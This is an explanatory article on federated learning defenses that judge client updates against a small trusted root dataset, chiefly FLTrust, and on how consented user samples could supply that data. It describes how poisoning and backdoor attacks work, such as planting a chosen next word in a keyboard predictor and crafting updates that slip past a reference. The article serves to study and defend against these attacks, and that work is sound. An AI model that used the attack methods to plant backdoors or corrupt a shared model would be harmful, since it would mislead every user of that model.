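# Small consented user samples as trusted root data in federated learning

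## Why a federated server needs trusted examples, and who can supply them

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that stays where people produced it. The participants, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server combines these changes, called updates, into a new version of the model. Because the server never receives the data, it has little basis for detecting an update designed to do harm.

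One remedy is to give the server a small set of trusted labeled examples, called a root dataset, and judge every update against them. The set may hold as few as a hundred examples, but somebody has to provide them. When the model learns from private messages or medical records, the natural source is people who agree to share some of theirs, which makes the root dataset a consented sample. How well the defense works then depends on who those people are and what they share, as well as on the algorithm.

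### One round of training on a keyboard app

By April 2017 Google was testing federated learning on Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. McMahan and Ramage (2017), in *Federated Learning*, described the task, which was to improve the search queries that the keyboard suggests. When a suggestion appears, the phone stores the context and whether the user clicked. Later, while the phone is idle, charging and on free Wi-Fi, it can take part in a round of training:

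1. The server sends the current model, with parameters w, to a selection of phones.
2. Each phone trains the model on its stored history, arrives at slightly different parameters wᵢ, and sends back the difference, gᵢ = wᵢ − w.
3. The server averages the differences, adds the result to w, and starts again with the improved model.

In the standard version of step 3, named FedAvg, a phone with more training examples counts for more in the average.

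*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes an English language model for Gboard that took three weeks to train, with 6,500 phones in each round. Over the 5,000 rounds that the paper uses in its privacy calculation, that makes 32.5 million updates, too many for anyone to check by hand. The system's designers also did not want anyone to inspect individual updates, because an update can leak information about the data behind it. McMahan and Ramage described a protocol called secure aggregation, which lets the server decrypt only the average of hundreds or thousands of updates.

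### What a malicious client can do

An attacker may infect real phones with malware or register fake ones. The attacker can then poison the updates these phones send, either by falsifying the training data and letting the training run as usual, or by skipping the training and writing the update directly. Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse at everything, until it is useless. Targeted poisoning, also called a backdoor, changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker has picked, so ordinary testing does not detect it.

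In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested a targeted attack on a word predictor like those in keyboards. They tried to make the model finish certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice, which could be an advertisement. Among 80,000 participants, 8 compromised ones were enough for the attack to succeed half the time. An attacker who could falsify only the training data needed 400. Researchers still use this kind of test. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, includes one that trains a predictor to follow "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious".

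The attack is easy because a single client can move an average to any value. If ten phones have equal weight and nine honest ones each send +0.1 for a parameter, the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −50.9, since (0.9 − 50.9)/10 = −5. The attacker scales up the desired result and subtracts what the other clients contribute. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that this works for all parameters at once, and for any weighted sum in which every client has nonzero weight.

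Their proof assumes an attacker who knows the other updates, which few real attackers would. This limitation matters little, since in experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single attacker taking part in one round could raise the backdoor's accuracy to 100%.

### Why it is not enough to discard outliers

The earliest defenses rely on the fact that an update of −50.9 stands out among nine of +0.1. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, which is 0.1 here. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates. If at most f of n clients are malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Their guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so the malicious clients must be a minority.

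A careful attacker can corrupt the model while controlling only a minority of clients. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treated the design of poisoned updates as an optimization problem, in which the attacker pushes the model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have moved, given the server's aggregation rule. With fewer than half the clients compromised, their attack raised the error rate of a digit classifier protected by Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. The poisoned updates stayed close enough to the honest ones for Krum to select them.

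The median also fails when most clients are malicious. If six of the ten phones send −5, the median is −5, and the four honest phones become the outliers. An attacker who can register fake clients can create that majority.

Honest clients also differ from one another. A teenager's phone holds different words from a solicitor's, and a children's hospital sees different diseases from a hospice. Such data is called non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples do not come from one common distribution. Honest updates then point in different directions, which makes a poisoned one harder to detect.

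*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows how disagreement among honest clients lowers the share of malicious clients that training can tolerate. Each honest client has a gradient, the direction in which its data would push the model. The paper assumes that the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean is at most G² + B²‖m‖², where ‖m‖ is the length of the mean gradient. G measures the disagreement that remains when the mean gradient is zero, and B measures how fast disagreement grows with that gradient. Once the malicious share of clients reaches 1/(2 + B²), no algorithm that works from the clients' updates alone can guarantee a useful model. This limit is the familiar one half when B = 0, one third when B = 1, and one sixth when B = 2.

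The proof shows why better statistics will not help. In the proof, a large middle group of clients sits between two small groups of equal size, one on either side. The updates are equally consistent with only the left group being malicious and with only the right group being malicious. Any model the server chooses will be badly wrong in one of these cases. The server therefore needs evidence from outside the updates to tell which case it is in.

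### Two ways to use a root dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue in *FLTrust* that earlier defenses fail because they lack a "root of trust": to the server, every client could be malicious. FLTrust provides one by having the server run the same training as a client in each round, using its own root dataset, to obtain a reference update g₀.

The server can then compare directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

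cos(gᵢ, g₀) = (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two updates' corresponding parameters, and the denominator is the product of the updates' lengths. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the reference update is (3, 4), a client's update of (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and (−3, −4) scores −1. An update of (300, 400) also scores 1, although it is 100 times as long as the reference, so a defense that uses this score has to control length separately. FLTrust rescales every update to the length of the reference.

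The other way is to test whether each update improves the model. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) has the server use a few examples to measure the model's loss, or how wrong its predictions are, before and after applying each update. An update's score is the fall in loss minus a penalty for the update's size. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. In theory, this works with only one honest client, as long as b is at least the number of malicious clients, but the server still has to guess that number.

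Fang and colleagues tested a related defense, in which the server removes the updates that lead to high loss on a validation set and then applies an outlier rule to the rest. It worked well against attacks designed for trimmed mean but poorly against attacks designed for Krum. Checking loss can also miss backdoors, because the loss will hardly change if an update leaves ordinary predictions intact and the root dataset contains no sentence about pasta from Astoria.

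Non-IID data remains a problem for both methods. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, point out that an honest client with unusual data can produce an update that differs from the reference update, and that FLTrust drops any update whose cosine similarity to the reference is below zero. Their method shifts such an update toward the reference and keeps part of it. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, move the scoring to intermediate servers, each responsible for a group of similar clients. They report an improvement of more than 50% over FLTrust under some attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

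Both methods also require the server to examine updates individually, which secure aggregation prevents. Operators who want to score clients have to either give up that protection or do the scoring where they cannot see the updates, such as in an enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor.

### Asking for data in a system built to avoid it

Organizations choose federated learning so that the server need not hold users' data. McMahan and Ramage describe it as development "with no direct access to or labeling of raw data". A root dataset fits awkwardly with this aim because it requires the server to hold some labeled data.

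Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, call it unrealistic to expect a server to own a clean root dataset that matches the clients' data. Their server instead generates synthetic examples from successive versions of the shared model and measures each client's loss on them. But to get trustworthy versions of the model, the server clusters the early updates and assumes that the largest cluster is honest, so the method again needs the honest majority that a root dataset was meant to make unnecessary.

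Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also consider a root dataset hard to build because of privacy and regulation. In *FL-OA*, they propose that an outside organization hold the dataset and audit the updates on the server's behalf. This leaves open whose examples the dataset contains and how the organization obtained them.

The objection is strongest against a server that needs a copy of its clients' data, and a root dataset is far smaller than that. Xiao and colleagues list several sources: relevant samples the server already has, data an institution owns, or a small set that people have given with explicit consent and someone has verified by hand. For a keyboard, the first two may not exist in usable form, so the examples may have to come from consenting people. These could be volunteers who respond to a public call, app users who opt in, company employees, or paid contributors.

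Google already collects data from two of these groups, though to improve its models and not to score clients. Volunteers can trace prompted words on the keyboard, and Google records the finger's path along with the word they submit. Google may also ask users who dictate to donate audio snippets, which it then stores on its servers. Cao and colleagues write that Google had its employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction, but McMahan and Ramage do not mention this in their 2017 announcement.

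Supplying data and labeling it are different jobs, but proposals often conflate them. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company could hire workers to label handwritten digits. Those workers vouch for the labels, but hiring them does not establish that the people who wrote the digits agreed to their use, or that the handwriting resembles what is on the clients' devices. On a keyboard, one person can do both jobs, since the next word a person types is the label for the words before it. With prompted text, the label is certain only because the person did not choose the words, so the sample may be weak evidence of how people actually write.

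### Four tests for a sample

A root dataset has to be clean, large enough, representative and lawfully held.

A clean root dataset has no poisoned examples and few wrong labels. Anyone who can add examples to it influences the standard the server uses to judge everyone else, and attackers can also respond to an open call for volunteers. Xiao and colleagues recommend inspecting the data manually, removing duplicates and suspicious samples, and checking the labels. All of this is feasible for a few hundred examples if someone is allowed to read them.

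It remains unsettled how many trusted examples the server needs. A reference update computed from a handful of examples mostly reflects their quirks. Cao and colleagues use about 100, while Xiao and colleagues use 3,000 by default, which they describe as in line with earlier work. Xie and colleagues score updates on only four examples at a time, but they draw new ones every round, so the server needs many more than four in total.

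A sample is representative if training on it moves the model in roughly the same direction as training on the honest clients' data would. *XFED* (2026), a paper on poisoning attacks, reports that when too much of FLTrust's root dataset comes from one class of examples, accuracy falls even without an attack, and attacks do more damage. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), by contrast, builds on a method in which the server's dataset is small and need not closely match the clients' data. With consented samples, the worry is that people who say yes differ from people who say no. Employees are easier to vet than strangers, but they are probably less like the average user.

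The operator needs a valid legal basis for keeping these examples and using them for this purpose. A user who lets a phone train on messages overnight has agreed to training that keeps the messages on the phone. Copying some of them to a server needs a separate justification, and what users would be agreeing to depends on the details of the defense. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the server send its trusted examples to every client, and that each client train on them alongside its own data. Those examples are meant to come from a public dataset, built through manual labeling or from open sources. If they were a user's messages instead, that user would have to consent to sharing them with every participant, including the malicious ones.

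## FLTrust: one hundred labeled examples held by the server

FLTrust is the best-known defense built on a root dataset, and many later proposals try to improve on it. Cao, Fang and colleagues presented it in 2021 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. They reported that a server with fewer than 100 labeled examples could train an accurate model even when 40% to 60% of its clients were malicious. The experiments used 100 examples by default. A consented sample may be harder to obtain than that small number suggests, because no call for volunteers could match the source of those examples.

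### How the server scores and combines updates

A round of FLTrust begins like any other, with each client i returning an update gᵢ. The server then takes four further steps:

1. It computes the reference update g₀ from the root dataset.
2. It gives each client a trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)). An update that points away from the reference scores zero.
3. It rescales each update to the length of the reference: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.
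4. It averages the rescaled updates using the trust scores as weights, g = Σ TSᵢḡᵢ / Σ TSᵢ, and moves the model to w + αg, where α is the learning rate.

A model with only two parameters is enough to show the effect. Suppose the reference update is (2, 0), which has length 2, and three clients reply:

| Client | Update sent | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
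| Honest | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Crude attacker | (−10, 2) | −0.98 | 0 | dropped |
| Subtle attacker | (6, 8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |

The combined update is [0.8 × (1.6, 1.2) + 0.6 × (1.2, 1.6)] / 1.4, or about (1.43, 1.37). Plain averaging would have given (−0.8, 3.73), which moves the first parameter backwards. Under FLTrust, the crude attacker has no effect. The subtle attacker turns the combined update to 44° from the reference, compared with 37° for the honest client alone.

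An attacker's update therefore gets less weight the further its direction deviates from the reference. An update at 60° to the reference has a weight of 0.5, and one at 80° has a weight of 0.17. The weights are relative, however, so if the honest clients' data differ so much from the root dataset that each client scores only 0.1, an attacker who scores 0.6 counts for as much as six of them.

The example also shows that the combined update can change a parameter about which the server has no evidence. The reference update g₀ is zero in the second parameter, but the combined update moves that parameter by 1.37 because the server uses the reference to score the clients and leaves it out of the average. The reference still limits how far the model moves, since the combined update can never be longer than g₀, and g₀ shrinks as the model comes to fit the hundred examples.

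FLTrust also does not weight clients by how much data they have. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which applies the method to fine-tuning an image model, notes that a client's influence depends only on the direction of its update. The paper also adds a rule for when every client scores zero. Step 4 would then divide zero by zero, so the server applies the reference update instead.

### Removing one step at a time

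Cao and colleagues tested what each step contributes by removing it. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and measured test error, the share of new images that the model misclassifies. The complete method had an error of 0.05 without an attack and at most 0.06 with one.

Without the clipping at zero in step 2, the error rose to 0.28 with no attack and to at least 0.90 under every attack. Random guessing among ten digits gives an error of 0.90. Without clipping, multiplying an update by its negative score reverses the update instead of removing it. Without the rescaling in step 3, attackers who magnified their updates raised the error to 0.94.

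Two other variants concern the root dataset more directly. In one, the server ignored the clients and trained only on its hundred examples, and the error was 0.21. A hundred examples are thus too few to train a good model, so the server still needs the clients, though they are enough for judging the clients' updates.

The other variant added the reference update to the average with a trust score of 1. This did little harm without an attack, when the error was 0.07, but the error reached 0.94 under an attack designed for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues had warned that a small root dataset may not match the clients' data, and that giving its update full weight reduces the honest clients' contribution.

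### The experiments of 2021

The full evaluation covers six datasets, two of which contain the same digits. For MNIST-0.1, Cao and colleagues distributed the images to clients at random. For MNIST-0.5, they split the clients into ten groups, one for each digit, and sent each image to its digit's group with probability 0.5 and otherwise to one of the other nine. They used the same uneven split for Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CH-MNIST (tissue images from colorectal cancer patients).

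HAR, the sixth dataset, is the only one in which each client is a real person. It contains smartphone sensor readings from 30 people, which the model classifies into six activities, such as walking and sitting. None of the six datasets contains text.

By default, 20% of the clients were malicious, and every client took part in every round. The server held 100 root examples and computed each reference update from a random batch of 32 of them, or 64 for CIFAR-10.

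Cao and colleagues tried four attacks that aim to raise the test error. One flips the labels in the malicious clients' training data. Two are the attacks that Fang and colleagues designed against Krum and trimmed mean. The fourth, an adaptive attack, searches in the same way for updates that defeat FLTrust, and its attacker knows the reference update and every honest client's score. The table gives each method's test error under whichever of the four attacks raised it most.

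| Dataset | Clients | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, worst attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| HAR | 30 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST | 40 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

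On CIFAR-10, FLTrust had an error of 0.20 under the adaptive attack, while plain averaging had an error of 0.90. On HAR, the same attack had almost no effect on plain averaging, whose error was 0.04, slightly lower than FLTrust's 0.05. But the attack designed for trimmed mean raised plain averaging's error on HAR to 0.32, so an attack tailored to one defense can be a poor test of another.

Cao and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack, in which malicious clients train on examples containing a hidden pattern and multiply their updates by the number of clients. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked every time on MNIST-0.5, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With FLTrust, it worked at most 3% of the time on any dataset.

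The share of malicious clients FLTrust can withstand depends on the attack. On MNIST-0.5, it kept its accuracy with up to 90% malicious clients under the older attacks. Under the adaptive attack, the share it could withstand ranged from about 40% on HAR to over 60% on MNIST-0.1. The outlier rules withstood much smaller shares. On MNIST-0.5, Krum failed with 10% malicious clients, and trimmed mean and the median failed with 40%.

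An independent benchmark, *SoK* (2025), broadly supports the result for updates that attackers write directly. In its tests on MNIST with 50 clients, FLTrust's accuracy fell by only about 1% as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48%. FLTrust was one of the two best defenses against such updates, but it was noticeably weaker against attackers who falsify their training data and then train as usual. This is plausible because an update produced by ordinary training tends to look more like an honest one.

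### How small and how lopsided the root dataset can be

Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST-0.5. One hundred examples were enough to bring the error under attack close to that of plain averaging with no attack, and larger sets reduced it only slightly. They used a single dataset of easy images, and the root dataset was always representative. An operator who asks for volunteers is likely to get a sample that is both small and unrepresentative, but Cao and colleagues did not vary size and representativeness together.

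FLTrust tests skew separately, with the root dataset fixed at 100 examples. The bias probability is the share of those examples that come from one chosen class, and the rest are drawn evenly from the other classes. With ten classes, a value of 0.1 means no skew. At 0.4, an MNIST root dataset has 40 images of the digit 1 and six or seven of each other digit. At 0.8, it has 80 images of the digit 1 and about two of each other digit.

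In the next table, each cell gives FLTrust's error without an attack, followed by its error under the worst of the same four attacks.

| Dataset | Bias probability 0.4 | Bias probability 0.6 | Bias probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 |
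| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 |

Cao and colleagues illustrate the effect of skew with MNIST-0.5, where the error under attack stays at or below 0.08 up to a bias probability of 0.4. Under the adaptive attack, it then rises to 0.13 at 0.6 and 0.90 at 0.8. The models for most of the other datasets fail at lower bias probabilities. At 0.6, the models for Fashion-MNIST and CH-MNIST are useless under attack, and the one for CIFAR-10 misclassifies two in three images.

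An operator who checks a consented sample only by looking at the finished model's accuracy could miss that the defense has stopped working. On Fashion-MNIST, a root dataset with a bias probability of 0.6 raises the error without an attack from 0.11 to 0.15, which could look like an ordinary shortfall in accuracy. With the same root dataset, an attacker can drive the error to 0.90.

In the same table, the adaptive attack produces an error of 0.12 on MNIST-0.1 at a bias probability of 0.6, while the older attack designed against Krum produces 0.89. An attacker who knows FLTrust fully should do at least as well as one who prepared for a different defense, so the adaptive attack's search must be missing better attacks.

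The likely reason is that the search tries only 100 random changes to each malicious update, in a model with well over 100,000 parameters. The results under the adaptive attack show how much damage this one search could do. A better search might do more, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

Bias probability measures only how far the mix of digits in a sample is skewed. Even in a heavily skewed root dataset, the images of each digit are a random selection from everyone's handwriting. Volunteers might supply every digit in the right proportion and still write differently from people who did not volunteer.

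The measure also suits tasks with few classes. In next-word prediction, each possible next word is a class. The Google Gboard model in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so a hundred examples with one next word each could cover at most 1% of it.

All these results date from 2021 and come from small models. Xiao and colleagues have since varied the size of the root dataset on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and *XFED* repeats the skew test on the Purchase dataset.

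### What the theorem would require

Cao and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let w* be the best possible model and wᵗ the model after t rounds. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for any number of malicious clients,

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

The first term is the distance from the starting model to the best one. It fades over the rounds as long as 1 − ρ lies between 0 and 1. The second term is the error that remains however long training continues, and it depends on the root dataset through

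Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2/|D₀|) √(d ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

Here |D₀| is the number of root examples, d is the number of model parameters, and σ₁ measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another.

The proof assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction from a single lowest point. A neural network's loss does not have this shape. The proof also assumes that the root dataset and every client's data are independent samples from one distribution. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020), which adapts the proof to a different defense, points out this second assumption and drops it.

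None of the six experiments satisfies both assumptions. The clients in MNIST-0.1 share one distribution, but the model is a neural network. HAR uses logistic regression, which has a convex loss, but each client is a different person.

Suppose the assumptions held anyway. The network for MNIST has two convolutional layers with 300 and 13,550 parameters, a fully connected layer with 125,100 and an output layer with 1,010, which makes 139,960 in all. (This count assumes that the convolutions do not pad the edges of the image. With padding the total would be about 260,000.) For |D₀| = 100 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives

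Δ₁ = σ₁ √(0.02 × (139,960 × 1.792 + 4.1)) ≈ 71σ₁

The remaining error is proportional to this number. Reducing Δ₁ to σ₁ would take about 500,000 root examples, more than eight times the size of the MNIST training set. The error in the reference would then be no larger than the variation between single examples.

The requirement grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Google's 2018 next-word model has 1.4 million parameters, so the same calculation gives about 5 million examples. Even the logistic regression for HAR, with 561 inputs and six activities, would need about 12,000 examples, more than the 10,299 in the whole dataset.

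More examples would not be enough to rescue the guarantee, because the first term never shrinks. The theorem defines

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL

where μ and L are the smallest and largest curvature that the assumptions allow, and Δ₂ is another error that falls as the root dataset grows. The proof sets α = μ/(2L²), which turns the last term into μ/L. Since μ cannot exceed L, the sum is always greater than 1, even for an infinitely large root dataset with Δ₂ = 0. If μ/L is 0.1, for example, the first and last terms add up to 0.999 + 0.1, or about 1.1. The bound then grows from round to round, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the final model.

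The problem is the promise to cover any number of malicious clients. Suppose all of them are malicious, the reference is again (2, 0), and each client sends (0.035, 2), which is at 89° to the reference. Each trust score is only 0.017, but the server divides by the sum of the scores, so the combined update is still (0.035, 2). The attackers have moved the model in a direction almost perpendicular to the reference. Some honest clients have to be present to outweigh them.

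The theorem therefore does not explain why a hundred examples worked in the experiments. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) gives a result under weaker assumptions for a related method that also weights clients by their agreement with a trusted reference. The result does not require convexity, and it allows the reference to differ from the honest clients' average gradient.

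Shestakov and colleagues assume that the squared difference between the reference and the honest average, ∇f, is at most η₀ + η₁‖∇f‖², where η₁ is below 1. If clients send their gradients uncompressed, the final bound contains a term 2η₀/(1 − η₁), which comes from the mismatch between the sample and the clients and which further training cannot remove. The bound also gets worse as the share of honest clients falls. Because it is stated in terms of the reference's accuracy, an operator cannot determine from it how many people to recruit.

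### Where the hundred examples came from

For the main experiments, Cao and colleagues pooled all the clients' clean training data, drew 100 examples at random, and removed those examples from the clients. In the slides for a talk, *Secure Federated Learning*, co-author Gong describes the server's dataset as "100 examples sampled from MNIST".

Drawing at random from everyone's data is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but a federated server could not recruit people this way. The random draw includes data from people who would have refused, whereas the server would have only what the people who agreed chose to share. Cao and colleagues drew the skewed root datasets from the same pool, changing only the proportions of the classes.

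If the server draws 100 examples at random from the 30 people in HAR, and each person has a similar amount of data, it will on average miss only one of them. Nearly every client will then have contributed to the data the server uses to judge it. A consented sample might instead consist of 100 examples from three people. HAR records which person produced each reading, so researchers could test the effect of such a sample by taking the root dataset from three people and using the other 27 as clients. Cao and colleagues did not report such a test.

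The only real precedent the FLTrust paper gives is a root dataset that, it says, Google's employees typed on Gboard. The paper's only source for this is the 2017 announcement by McMahan and Ramage, which does not mention the dataset and describes better language models for the keyboard only as a hope.

Google's later publications do not supply the missing evidence. In the 2018 paper on next-word prediction, the server held text from users who had opted in to sharing snippets. The researchers used it to train and evaluate models, not to score clients.

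*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that ran Gboard's training. Engineers could use substitute data for development, such as Wikipedia text in place of typed messages. The system relied on remote attestation to guard against poisoning. This Android feature helps a server check that it is dealing with a genuine device and app. Bonawitz and colleagues add that attestation would not stop someone from steering the model with many genuine phones. Their system could also run secure aggregation, which rules out FLTrust's scoring.

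Google employees may still have typed test sentences for some internal purpose. The FLTrust paper acknowledges a Google research award, so its authors may have known something Google had not published. But the source the paper cites does not support the claim, and nothing in these publications shows Google using employees' typing to decide which clients to trust.

Cao and colleagues had a practical reason to favor employees. They accept that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset, which could happen if the examples come from the internet or a malicious insider handles them. A company that has its own staff write and label a hundred examples can keep closer control of them.

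The FLTrust paper also suggests, as future work, dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust and giving the more trusted parts more influence on the result. An operator could then combine a few examples from employees with a larger number from volunteers.

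## How small the sample can be: tests from 2025 and 2026

Cao and colleagues varied the size of FLTrust's root dataset only on MNIST's easy images. Later tests used harder photographs, census records and shopping data, with root datasets of 50 to 6,000 examples. They confirm that about a hundred examples can separate honest clients from crude attackers. In the most direct test, however, the final model was much worse unless the server held well over a thousand examples. All of these tests took their trusted examples from the same benchmarks as the clients' data, so the results show the effect of size when nobody has declined to take part.

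### Grad-BANT with 100 to 2,000 images

In October 2026, Shestakov and colleagues tested how much the size of the trusted sample matters to Grad-BANT, the method behind their non-convex bound. Grad-BANT's score for client i is

θᵢ = ⟨g₀, gᵢ⟩ − (Lγ/2)‖gᵢ‖²

where g₀ and gᵢ are the server's and the client's gradients, ⟨g₀, gᵢ⟩ is their inner product (the numerator of cosine similarity), γ is the step size, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The second term penalizes long gradients, so an attacker gains nothing by magnifying one. A client that scores zero or less has no influence in that round.

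Ten clients trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 photographs spread evenly among them. Six were malicious and trained on flipped labels. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which the server trained on its own images without clients.

| Trusted images | Rounds to reach 80% accuracy | Best accuracy in 100 rounds | Accuracy after the last round | Best accuracy from these images alone |
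|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 0.844 | 0.683 | 0.287 |
| 500 | 65 | 0.841 | 0.674 | 0.439 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.839 | 0.622 | 0.542 |
| 1,500 | 65 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.609 |
| 2,000 | 66 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.653 |

(The paper's text gives higher federated accuracies, 0.894 with 100 images and 0.913 with 1,500, which do not match its own table. Either way, the clients add a great deal.)

Sample size hardly affects the model's best accuracy, but it does affect accuracy after the last round. With 1,000 images or fewer, accuracy reaches about 84% and then falls by 16 to 22 points. An operator could stop at the best round, but would need more labeled data to find it. The sudden improvement at 1,500 images may be partly due to chance, because the table gives one figure per setting with no measure of spread, and the model ended up less accurate with 1,000 images than with 100.

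The sample-size tests were also run under conditions that favored the defense. In the paper's main comparison, Grad-BANT's accuracy was 0.862 against label flipping, but only 0.620 when 40% of clients sent random vectors and 0.539 under ALIE, an attack that keeps its changes within the normal spread of honest gradients. Uneven data lowered accuracy under label flipping from 0.862 to 0.742 in the most skewed case. Shestakov and colleagues did not vary the sample size in any of these harder settings, where a better reference might have mattered more.

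### Why a noisy reference can still rank clients

A model trained on the hundred images alone gets 29% of test images right, but the same images are enough to identify the honest clients, because ranking updates takes much less information than training a model.

Think of the reference update as the true direction, which an unlimited sample would give, plus sampling noise. Let B be the noise-to-signal ratio of a single example, meaning the expected squared length of its noise divided by the squared length of the true direction. Averaging n independent examples divides the squared noise by n. In a model with many parameters, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so by Pythagoras' theorem the expected cosine similarity between the reference and the truth is about

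1 / √(1 + B/n)

Suppose B is 400. Samples of 50, 100, 400 and 1,600 examples then give cosines of 0.33, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. (The value 400 is only for illustration, since B depends on the task, the model and the stage of training.)

At 100 examples, the noise in the reference is twice as long as the signal. A server that followed this reference would mostly learn the peculiarities of those examples, but FLTrust and Grad-BANT use it only to score the clients.

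By the same formula, an honest client with 600 examples sends an update that has a cosine of 0.77 with the true direction. Its noise is unrelated to the server's, so its expected score is the product of its cosine and the server's, about 0.77 × 0.45 = 0.35. A malicious client that sends the same update reversed scores about −0.35. The server's noise shrinks every expected score by the same factor, so their order stays the same, and the factor cancels out when FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores.

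Each score also has a random error, because the server's noise may point slightly toward or away from a particular update. If the noise is spread evenly over D directions, this error is about 1/√D. Gradient noise tends to be concentrated in far fewer directions than the model has parameters, but even with D = 400 the error is only 0.05. That is small compared with the gap between 0.35 and −0.35, but too large for finer distinctions. If a second client's update had a cosine of 0.70 with the truth, its expected score would be 0.31, and the server could easily rank the two clients in the wrong order.

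A small sample is much more dangerous if the attacker knows what is in it. The attacker can then estimate the true direction from honest updates, work out the noise in the reference, and build an update that exploits it. Suppose the attacker's update points 120° away from the truth, with the rest of its length along the server's noise. With 100 trusted examples, it scores

−0.5 × 0.45 + 0.87 × 0.89 = 0.55

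which is higher than the honest client's 0.35. With 1,600 examples, the same construction scores −0.06, and FLTrust drops it. A larger sample therefore protects against a leak in a way that tests with uninformed attackers cannot show. Volunteers complicate this, since each of them knows part of the sample.

The ratio B also grows during training. Early on, the gradients from most examples point in similar directions. Near the end they largely cancel, so the average gradient shrinks toward zero while individual gradients still differ. If B rises to 10,000, a hundred examples give a reference with a cosine of only 0.10, and the honest client's expected score falls to 0.02. This is below the random error of 0.05, so the server can no longer reliably distinguish the client from an attacker. Raising the cosine back to 0.45 would take 2,500 examples.

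This fits the late drop in accuracy with Grad-BANT's smaller samples, although Shestakov and colleagues did not measure B and other causes are possible. It also suggests that a simple precaution would be to stop training, or stop accepting large changes, once the honest clients' scores are close to zero.

### What extra examples buy in theory

A result from 2026 describes more exactly how error falls as the trusted sample grows. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, combine the trusted gradient with the clients' gradients in three steps:

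1. The server removes gradients that lie far from the rest along the directions of greatest variation.
2. It finds the few directions in which the remaining gradients still vary most, where an attacker may have shifted the average.
3. It takes the trusted gradient's value in those directions and the clients' average in all the others.

The trusted examples thus settle only the few directions in dispute. Up to a constant factor, the expected error in the resulting gradient is at most

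(σ/√α) × (1/√n + 1/√k)

where n is the number of trusted examples, k is the number of examples each client holds, α is the share of clients that are honest, and σ bounds the noise of one example's gradient in any single direction. This version assumes that the attacker corrupts clients at random. If the attacker can choose them after seeing their gradients, the last term becomes 1/√(αk).

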